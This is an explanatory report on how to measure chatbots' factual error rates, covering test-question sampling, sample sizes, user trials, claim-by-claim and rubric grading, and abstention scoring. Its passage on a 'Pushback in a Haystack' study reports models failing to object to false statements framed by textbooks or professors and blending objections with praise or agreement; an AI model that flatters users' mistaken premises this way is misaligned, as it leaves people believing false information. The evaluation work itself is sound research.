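The two companies' results on money conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI's figure of under 1% for finance and tax is a share of claims, while Saturn's 57% is a share of whole answers. Some of Saturn's failures were also omissions, which a grader looking for false claims would not normally count. Claude Opus 5, the best model in Saturn's test, failed on 39% of answers. If its mix of failures matched the average model's, about 17% of its answers failed for a reason other than incompleteness, though this is only an estimate because stronger models may fail in different ways. Saturn's hard questions could easily explain much of the remaining gap, so both companies' counts could be correct.

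### What is known about current models

According to the best figures, roughly one in every 16 to 21 everyday answers from OpenAI's stronger models with search on contains a major false claim. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, in which models graded the answers, and the newest dates from December 2025. Quick models and answers without search seem to do worse, with major false claims in around one answer in eight or nine. None of these figures properly covers omissions, so the share of answers that could mislead someone is probably higher.

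Saturn's test usefully ranks 2026 models on British money questions, though it marks them much more strictly than most users would. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra come from conversations that users had flagged, so they don't give the model's error rate in ordinary use. None of the audits in the table independently measures current models on a representative sample of everyday questions.

Many everyday subjects hardly feature in these studies. A home cook, a tenant seeking a rebate or a buyer with a faulty washing machine would have to rely on error rates measured for news, health or pensions. Repair instructions may be more reliable than tax advice because manufacturers publish them, or less reliable because they vary from one model number to the next. Neither an average across all ChatGPT use nor a test made up entirely of trick questions about health can show which is the case.

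## Which questions should a fair test ask, how many, and with which users?

A fair test needs questions like the ones people ask, and enough of them that luck doesn't decide the result. For some subjects it also needs real people to ask them. Researchers built the best-known question sets for other purposes.

### Three well-known question sets

SimpleQA measures whether a model can answer short factual questions. OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write the questions (*Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and most had to make GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 hallucinate. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions where the two answers matched. This left 4,326 questions, such as which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the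 2022 World Cup.

A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and 5.6% of their answers differed from the agreed ones. OpenAI traced about half of these differences to mistakes in the check and half to real faults, such as ambiguous questions. It therefore estimates that about 3% of the set is faulty, so even a perfect chatbot would probably score only about 97%.

At launch, GPT-4o scored below 40% on SimpleQA without web search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking has reached 95.1% with search, which leaves little room to tell good chatbots apart. The score is also little evidence of how accurately a chatbot answers questions about refund deadlines. SimpleQA's rules would exclude the washing-machine buyer's question, because the answer depends on the country and changes when the law does. OpenAI says it is an open question whether models that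 are accurate in short answers are also accurate in long ones.

LongFact tests long answers. A program splits each answer into claims and runs several Google searches on each one, and a language model decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that test sets like this one mostly cover topics that are well documented on the web. Even without search, GPT-5 models hallucinate in about 1% of claims on LongFact, well below the rates OpenAI found on real ChatGPT traffic in August 2025.

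HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, is deliberately difficult. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three rounds. The model must cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source is wrong, doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

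Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%, but its rate without search was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 Thinking had rates of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These averages are hard to interpret because they combine the share of claims that were hallucinated in three subjects with the share of whole responses that contained a hallucination in programming. A true claim can also count as a hallucination. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 with search gave a faulty reference for 7.0% of its claims, but for 29.5% the source didn't support the details. Fan and colleagues note that models often can't open the PDFs of papers, so some of those details may have been right but badly sourced.

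Without search, GPT-5 hallucinated in 71.8% of cases on HalluHard, although models in its family can have a hallucination rate as low as about 1% on LongFact. Both figures are correct, but one of HalluHard's medical questions calls for a discussion of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment "according to authoritative guidelines", which few everyday users would ask for.

In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that models made more errors in later rounds in the subjects that required citations, and that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first round came back later. A test that stops after one question will miss this. They also compared real but obscure subjects, such as little-known artworks in local galleries, with invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented subjects and guessed more often about the obscure ones. Everyday questions often concern obscure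 things that exist, like the drain filter on one model of washing machine, so a test that relies on made-up products could make a chatbot look more cautious than it is.

### Drawing questions from real conversations

The most direct way to get everyday questions is to pick conversations at random from a log of real use. OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT, but outsiders need another source. Some people consent to share their conversations, as participants in the Rutgers collection did, and others ask their questions in public. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), the study of four chatbots by Draelos and colleagues, used 222 patient questions about internal medicine, women's health and children's health.

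Both sources are imperfect samples. People who share their conversations may leave out the embarrassing ones, and patients who write to doctors may describe their symptoms more carefully than they would to a chatbot. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing the mix of topics with the published figures on what people ask, but they can't correct for questions that nobody shares.

Researchers also have to decide whether to sample messages or users from a log. If they pick messages at random, someone who sends 200 a week counts a hundred times as much as someone who sends two. That is right for estimating how many of a chatbot's answers are wrong, but to estimate the risk to a typical user, researchers should first pick people at random and then pick from each person's questions.

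When no suitable log exists, researchers have to write the questions. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested models with more than 22,000 prompts modelled on citizens' questions, such as "How do I apply for universal credit?", and compared the answers with official government sources. Many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on specialised or less common questions, and the institute found a "long tail" of poor answers from every model it tested. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

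If the worst answers are to rare questions, the measured error rate depends heavily on the share of rare questions in the test. Asking the same number of questions about every government service would overstate the error rate, while testing only the most popular services would understate it. Adding more questions in the wrong proportions wouldn't correct the bias.

### Extra weight on rare, serious questions

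Questions about chest pain or an overdose may be so rare that even a large, purely random sample contains only a handful. Researchers can solve this by dividing the questions into groups, called strata, by topic and by how much harm a wrong answer could do, and then sampling each group separately.

Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, sorted Japanese symptom descriptions into mild, intermediate and "red-flag" groups, with the last covering symptoms that need urgent care. The model kept recommending too little urgency for red-flag cases, even at a setting that made its answers more repeatable. An average over all three groups could have hidden this. However, each group had only 24 cases, and even a perfect score on 24 cases would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 12%.

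Oversampling serious questions distorts the overall error rate, but researchers can undo the distortion. They multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of real use and add the results:

*p* = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

where *W* is a stratum's share of real questions and *p* with the same number is its error rate. Suppose that 5% of real questions are high-stakes, that a chatbot gets 12% of those wrong, and that it gets 4% of the rest wrong. The true overall rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 12%, or 4.4%. A test with 500 questions of each kind would find errors in about 8% of its answers, and the weights bring that back to 4.4%.

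The table compares this test with a simple random sample of the same size. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| 1,000 questions | High-stakes questions | Margin on the high-stakes error rate | Margin on the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 | ±9.0 points | ±1.3 points |
| 500 from each stratum, reweighted | 500 | ±2.8 points | ±1.6 points |

The overall figure becomes slightly less precise, while the high-stakes figure goes from nearly useless to fairly good. That seems worthwhile for a test meant to protect people, as long as the researchers know what share of real use each type of question makes up. If high-stakes questions make up 10% of use, the overall rate is 4.8%.

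### The user's own wording and country

Researchers tend to clarify a question before testing it so that it has a clear answer, but this removes one of the things that make everyday questions hard. When the consumer group Which? asked chatbots "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT answered that it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries that share an external border. The law requires it only of people who travel on a visa, which UK residents didn't need. A tester who had rewritten the question as "Does a UK resident need travel insurance to visit France without a visa?" would have given ChatGPT the detail it missed.

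The tester needs the country, date and product to grade the answer, but the chatbot should receive only what the user would have typed and any information it normally has, such as the user's location. The chatbot can then answer a vague question well by stating which cases its answer applies to, or by first asking where the user lives.

The instructions that testers add can matter too. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 sets of conditions, which produced 960 responses. The tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies.

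In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam: the tool had to pick A, B, C or D, was told not to use some of its knowledge and could not ask questions. They gave five recent models 17 scenarios, both in the exam format and as messages a patient might write, and blame the format for the failures. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that the 52% predicts what happens at home. But they ran only a partial replication and did not test ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown how often it would fail with patients' own messages.

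### Questions that contain a mistake

Real logs contain questions built on a mistaken assumption, like the buyer's "60-day refund period", and researchers should keep them unchanged. TechRound reported that Which?'s test included a question about ISAs, British tax-free savings accounts, that deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both answered without correcting the figure, and someone who followed their guidance could have paid in too much.

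A test's result depends on how the question presents the mistake. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models with false statements made from exam questions, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In one version, the user asked directly whether the statement was true. In the others, a student wanted study material about it or a professor wanted academic papers, without asking whether it was true. Most models objected less often in these versions, even to statements they could identify as false when asked directly. They also objected less when the user said the statement came from a textbook than when it came from a friend.

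Across all the student and professor prompts, 65.3% of responses contained some objection. Many of these objections were indirect, and 29.4% of responses mixed an objection with praise or agreement. In an experiment with 300 people, readers sometimes thought a response was neutral or confirmed the false statement even though it contained an objection. A test that only records whether the chatbot objected can count an answer as a success when the user would still believe the mistake.

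These were academic statements, so the percentages may not carry over to questions about savings accounts, but the design does. A test should mention the mistake in passing, as a user would, and then check whether a reader of the answer would know the right fact. A fair average should count such questions only as often as users ask them, so researchers can treat them as another stratum. They can estimate its share of all questions from a log, include extra examples to measure its error rate well, and then reweight the results to match that share.

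### The product people use

The answers a chatbot gives on a phone depend on more than its language model. The company adds its own instructions and decides when the chatbot searches the web. The chatbot may also remember earlier conversations, and the company can send a free user's question to a smaller model. Researchers often bypass all this by using an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions straight to a model. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for example, tested all 15 through an API.

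OpenAI and Google disputed how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested their chatbots. From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each false claim they were about to debunk and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models through APIs. They found 39 major errors in the first five months, such as describing AI-generated images as real photographs. OpenAI replied that the trial had not tested the usual ChatGPT experience, and that many prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, which affected how the results should be read. Google said the trial had used outdated Gemini models, and that when it repeated the test on the Gemini website, the chatbot consistently debunked the claims.

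Google's first point is fair for two of the three Gemini models, since Full Fact tested versions 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro as well as 3.1 Pro. The retest is weaker evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the fact checks were probably online. Full Fact had already seen several models correct themselves by citing its articles. The retest therefore doesn't show what the website would have answered while the false claim was spreading, when people most needed to know.

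An API still lets researchers fix the model's version and ask thousands of questions cheaply, while collecting answers from an app is slow. A sensible compromise is to run the full set through the API and a random few hundred of the same questions through the app, on both free and paid accounts. If the error rates differ, the app's rate is the one that matters to users.

### The same question on different days

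Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, makes a good case for testing on more than one day. For ten weeks from mid-July, the charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. It marked the answers to 22 questions for accuracy, use of sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving a balanced account of political matters. TRT Haber, a Turkish news service, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

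Many answers were reliable, but some changed from day to day. Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy. On some days, several models correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots said asylum seekers receive £8.86 a week, a rate that the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025.

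One of Gemini's errors shows how a search can produce a new mistake from correct figures. On 4 August, Gemini was asked how many migrants had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and got 12,210, which still included the people who had arrived on 1 August. Gemini might have answered correctly a day earlier or later, with different figures on the page.

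Full Fact also found that several models gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Repeating a question won't by itself reveal an error like that, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every day. Repetition does reveal unstable answers, and also outdated ones if testers record the date. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats one of its chatbot audits weeks later will probably get different outputs.

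Two people who ask the same question on the same day can also get different answers, partly because models choose words with some randomness. To measure this variation, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* sent each original message to the same chatbot two more times and calculated how closely the three recommendations agreed.

For estimating an overall error rate, spreading different questions over many days is better than asking them all on one day, because answers from the same day all come from one version of the product and may share the same search fault. Repeating a smaller group of questions daily can then show how stable the answers are.

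### How many answers

Suppose a chatbot's true answer error rate is about 5%, and researchers want to know it to within one percentage point. For a large random sample, the 95% margin is

*e* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of independent answers. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² ≈ 1,825.

If a chatbot gets about 5% of its answers wrong, a test of about 1,825 answers would find about 91 errors and put the rate between about 4% and 6%. Halving that one-point margin would take four times as many answers, about 7,300, while a two-point margin would take only about 460. Each figure that the researchers want to report needs its own sample, so one-point margins for ten topics, each with an error rate near 5%, would take about 18,250 answers.

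Comparing chatbots can take more questions than testing one. If each chatbot gets different questions, researchers need about 8,200 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 6% error rate at the usual significance level. Detecting the difference between 5% and 10% takes about 430 answers each. Giving both chatbots the same questions usually reduces these numbers, because both then face the same hard questions. A test of 100 questions is too small to rank chatbots that are nearly equal.

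Rare errors need a different calculation. If researchers want to show that dangerous answers occur less than once in 1,000, they need about 3,000 answers with no dangerous one among them, by the rule of three. If one answer is dangerous, they need about 4,700 in total. Even a chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without a dangerous one. A developer who repeats the test until the chatbot passes has not shown much, so the researchers should fix the number of answers in advance.

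### Rewordings are cheap but repetitive

All of these figures assume independent answers, but a chatbot that has the wrong refund deadline will probably get most rewordings of a question about it wrong. Researchers still have good reason to use rewordings, because a language model can produce five in seconds, while an expert can take an hour to write a new question and establish its correct answer.

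The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, applies here too, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so researchers would need 5,475 answers instead of 1,825. They would have to write only 1,095 different questions, though, compared with 1,825 if they used each question once.

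| Versions of each question | Answers needed | Different questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| 2 | about 2,740 | about 1,370 |
| 5 | 5,475 | 1,095 |
| 20 | about 19,200 | about 960 |

With *m* versions of each question and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the test needs *n*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*) different questions, which never falls below *nρ*. At a correlation of 0.5, it needs at least about 913 different questions, however many versions of each it uses. Two or three versions of each question save a fair amount of expert work, but further versions save little more.

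The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Researchers can estimate the real value by running a pilot with a few hundred questions, each worded in several ways. They should include wordings that users have typed, because a model's rewordings may all be equally clear, which would make the answers look more consistent than they would be in real use.

Published tests often contain far more answers than questions. The next table shows how many independent answers three such tests would each be equivalent to if the correlation were only 0.2. The correlation is invented, and the count for Full Fact assumes that each chatbot answered all 22 questions on all 70 days.

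| Test | Answers or claims | Separate questions or cases | Equivalent independent answers at *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, one model on legal cases | up to 1,500 claims | 100 conversations | about 395 |
| ChatGPT Health triage test | 960 | 60 | 240 |
| Full Fact, one chatbot | 1,540 | 22 | about 104 |

Both tests had good reasons for this design. The ChatGPT Health test used 16 conditions to show how changes to a case affect the answer, and Full Fact repeated its questions to study consistency. But their totals give a misleading idea of how precisely the results apply to questions outside the tests.

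Researchers also need to keep some questions private. Full Fact published its questions and reference answers, so others can check its work, but developers can also train models on this material, perhaps by accident. A later round should therefore include new questions.

### Why some tests need people

A test that uses real questions in their original wording still leaves out the user, who may add a detail or misunderstand the reply before acting on it. This hardly matters when the question is about a shop's opening hours. It matters more with symptoms or a contract dispute, because the answer depends on what the user thinks to mention, and a correct answer helps only if the user picks it out and follows it.

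Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens at each of these steps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom each read one or two scenarios and decided what to do and which conditions might be responsible.

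The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
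|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | somewhat under half | no significant difference from the model users |

The control group, which did not use the models, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who did (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), even though the models could identify a relevant condition nearly every time. Participants across all four groups chose the right course of action 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

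A test of the models alone would have suggested that they give excellent help with diagnosis. A test of people using the models, without a control group, would have shown that people often made mistakes, but not whether they would have done better without a chatbot. That comparison also depends on random assignment, because if people had chosen their own method, those who were good at describing symptoms might all have picked the same one.

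Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models were given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and participants added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants also often failed to use the information in the models' replies. The replies included an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

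Small differences in wording also had large effects. Two participants sent the model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to seek emergency care.

Cheaper substitutes for testing with real people did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and on several topics a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios showed no relationship to those of real participants. HalluHard also uses a model to play the user, so its later rounds may differ from conversations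 with people in ways nobody has measured.

### Objections and later trials

The three models were old by the time the study appeared in 2026. One of the researchers replies in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage by newer systems suggest the same problems remain. This is only a partial answer because the ChatGPT Health test, for example, used a newer system but no members of the public, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues dispute its format. A newer model that asks better questions could close much of the gap, or users could still overlook its advice. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

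The participants were also acting. They were paid £2.25, had no pain or fear, and knew only what was in the scenario. Someone with a real headache can answer a follow-up question about it and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be too frightened to do so. The study also used only ten scenarios. All the groups faced the same ones, so the comparison between groups is fairly safe, but the researchers acknowledge that the percentages could be quite different for rarer illnesses.

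Other kinds of user can benefit a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases of rheumatic disease, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On one case, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did. Medical students probably know which findings to mention and how to judge a list of suggestions. The two trials differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that results from testing a chatbot with trained users should not be applied to everyone.

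*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) describes a much larger trial, which Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. Participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an AI system that guided them through set steps. Independent clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and the people who had them more often felt prepared. The trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than none, because every participant had some kind of chatbot. Feeling prepared is also different from making the right decision, so the trial neither confirms nor contradicts the findings of Bean and colleagues.

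The same design would suit many everyday subjects. For the washing machine, researchers could give people the order confirmation and a description of the fault, then randomly assign them to use a chatbot or their usual sources. They would measure whether each person rejected the machine in writing within 30 days. That would capture the effects of a wrong deadline, a failure to mention writing, and any misreading by the buyer. If half the people using their usual sources succeeded, researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% with the chatbot. They would also need to test several disputes, because a result from one washing machine could depend on a single deadline.

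## How can answers be graded when graders also miss errors?

Human and model graders both miss some errors and flag some correct statements as wrong. Researchers can reduce these mistakes by checking an answer in small pieces against evidence. They can also measure how often the grader is wrong and adjust the final error rate accordingly.

### Checking one claim at a time

In the standard method, the grader splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one, marks it true, false or undecidable, and adds up the marks.

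In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied an early version of this method to short biographies of 183 people, written by three AI systems. One group of freelancers split each biography into "atomic facts", statements containing a single piece of information each. Another group checked every fact against Wikipedia and marked it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, so one mark per sentence would have been too crude. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search. Those systems are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

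Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also wrote a program that finds Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether they support each fact. The program's overall scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. That is weaker evidence that it grades single claims correctly, because a grader that wrongly accepts ten false claims and wrongly rejects ten true ones still gets the average right.

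SAFE, the grading program that came with the LongFact questions, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. According to Fan and colleagues, SAFE runs five searches for each claim, but the model that judges the claim gets only the snippets Google shows for each link. SAFE can therefore reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

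### Model graders with web access

Newer graders open web pages to check claims. In its 2025 tests on public question sets, OpenAI had its o3 model list the relevant claims in each answer. Another instance of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, browsed the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. The grader that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard reads full pages and PDFs, and checks after each search whether it has enough evidence to stop.

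To test how well automated graders do, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims about research papers. The two postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The HalluHard grader agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, an OpenAI model with web search 84.9% and SAFE 81.8%. The best and worst graders differed by only about seven claims, so the ranking is tentative.

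*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to everyday ones, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. The questions were drawn from misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged 1,913 claims from 170 chatbot answers, using only pages from approved sites, such as government, newspaper and company sites. The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 text from the page that the annotators had relied on, but each model's verdicts matched the annotators' on only about 74% or 75% of claims.

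Both models were less accurate on the claims that mattered most, those that directly answered the question. GPT-5.1 was right 70.7% of the time on these claims and 74.7% on supplementary ones, while Sonnet 5 was right 67.0% and 77.0% of the time. Only Sonnet 5's gap was statistically significant. Supplementary claims outnumber direct ones by about two and a half to one, so a grader's average accuracy depends mostly on them and can hide a weakness on direct claims.

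Some graders also rely on the answer they are supposed to check. When Niwa and colleagues showed a small Japanese model the whole answer along with the claim and the evidence, the share of claims it marked as true rose from 54% to 93%. The surrounding text affected GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 far less.

Other grading failures are harder to measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models used as graders in medicine, describes graders that invented flaws or misdescribed the answers they were grading. It also warns that a grader from the same model family as the chatbot may miss the same errors the chatbot makes. If both learned the old refund deadline from the same web pages, the grader is likely to accept it. Web access helps only if the grader searches for the deadline and relies on what it finds over what it learned in training.

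### Grading the washing-machine answer

Once the grader knows the buyer's country and the date of the question, it splits the reply about the broken washing machine into claims. The original list has eight claims, but "the buyer can still ask for a repair or a replacement" could count as two, which would make nine. One false claim would then be 11.1% of the total instead of 12.5%, so researchers who compare chatbots should split all the answers in the same way.

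A grader's verdict also depends on the evidence it reads. A search for the refund deadline might return a snippet with "60 days" from the neighbouring country's consumer office. A grader that reads only snippets could mark the claim true, while one that opens the page could see which country it covers. If the deadline fell from 60 days to 30 last year, the grader also needs to know to judge the claim as of the day the buyer asked. Niwa and colleagues recorded such a date for every claim, because the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time.

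Giving a model grader the right answer doesn't fully solve the problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found, in experiments with swapped reference answers, that model graders often failed to follow the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. A recently changed law creates the same conflict, so a grader may have the new 30-day rule in its instructions and still accept the old answer of 60 days.

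Suppose the grader correctly marks the deadline as wrong, confirms six other claims and finds nothing official about whether an order confirmation counts as proof of purchase. That last claim is undecidable, so the claim error rate depends on how the researchers treat it. The rate is 14% if they leave it out, 12.5% if they count it as true and 25% if they count it as false.

The range can be much wider in practice. Niwa and colleagues marked 929 claims true, 250 false and 559 undecidable, and excluded the rest as opinions or other statements that nobody could check. Of the claims marked true or false, 21% were false. With the undecidable claims included, the error rate would be 14% if they were all true and 47% if they were all false. Researchers who publish a single error rate without explaining how they handled undecidable claims therefore leave out important information.

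Adding up claims also counts a major error, such as the wrong refund deadline, the same as a minor one. Only a quarter of the claims in the Japanese answers directly answered the question, so a separate error rate for those claims is useful.

To save money, researchers often check only some of the claims. Fan and colleagues sampled five from each answer, which is a sound way to estimate the claim error rate but would understate the answer error rate. A random five of the eight washing-machine claims would include the wrong deadline only 62.5% of the time, and otherwise the answer would seem to have no errors. The sample must also be random, because Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of an answer were wrong more often than those near the beginning.

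### What a list of claims leaves out

The grader has now found the wrong deadline but not the missing rule about writing, because the reply contains no claim about that rule for the grader to check. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not count such omissions, and that a system can raise its score by writing fewer facts.

A reply could also get the emphasis wrong, for example by putting the deadline after five paragraphs about repairs, and every claim would still pass. Advice that is true in general but unsuitable for the person, such as the adult dose of a medicine when the question was about a child, would also pass.

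A rubric is a list of things that a good answer to a particular question should or shouldn't contain, which experts write before they see the answers. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 HealthBench conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points and may concern accuracy, completeness or safety, such as whether the answer sends the person for urgent care when necessary (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

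An invented rubric for the washing machine shows the difference. The last column scores the same reply with the deadline corrected but the rule about writing still missing.

| Criterion | Points | Original reply | Deadline corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the 30-day deadline | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Says that the buyer must reject the machine in writing | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the shop as responsible | +5 | 5 | 5 |
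| Explains what counts as proof of purchase | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives a deadline that is too late | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total out of 30 | | 0 | 20 |

The original reply is 87.5% correct when graded claim by claim, and the corrected one is 100% correct. They score 0% and 67% on the rubric, which is closer to their value for the buyer. But 67% is still too high for a reply that would let the buyer lose the refund by telephoning. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning that points for one criterion can make up for failing another. Researchers who want to know whether an answer is safe to follow should treat some criteria as essential and fail any answer that misses one.

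Rubrics can miss errors too, because their writers can't foresee every false statement. If the reply had invented a £50 collection fee, no line in the table would have deducted points for it. A thorough test needs a rubric to catch the omission and a check of the claims to catch the fee.

When there are thousands of answers to grade, a model usually applies the rubric. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that model graders don't reliably apply criteria as fixed rules and can mistake surface features for quality. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes the same weakness when models grade long answers, where a well-organised answer full of background can get a high grade without addressing the user's question.

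### The effect of length

Even a perfect grader would tend to give long answers more rubric points, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore adjusts its HealthBench scores. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and every 500 characters beyond that cost 2.99 points out of 100. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The adjustment is large enough to change the order of OpenAI's own models:

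| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Terra ranks first before the adjustment, and Astra does after it. OpenAI chose the size of the penalty and benefits from the result, since Astra is its flagship, but it publishes both sets of scores. OpenAI also thinks HealthBench is close to the point where the remaining differences between top models are mostly noise. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Astra leads on that test with or without the adjustment, but the test measures how well models help doctors rather than patients.

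Longer answers raise the answer error rate, so a chatbot that writes more can score better on a rubric but worse on a count of faulty answers.

### Credit for "I don't know"

A chatbot that admits it doesn't know the refund deadline is less useful than one that gives the right deadline, but much safer than one that makes it up. If a score counts only correct answers, admitting ignorance and making up a deadline earn the same credit. Counting correct, wrong and abstained answers separately fixes this.

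In OpenAI's comparison of two small models on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini had slightly lower accuracy than o4-mini. But when it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

A scoring rule can combine the three counts by giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The table adds a larger model from OpenAI's tests. All scores are per 100 questions, and the models did not use web search.

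| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 15 | −65 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

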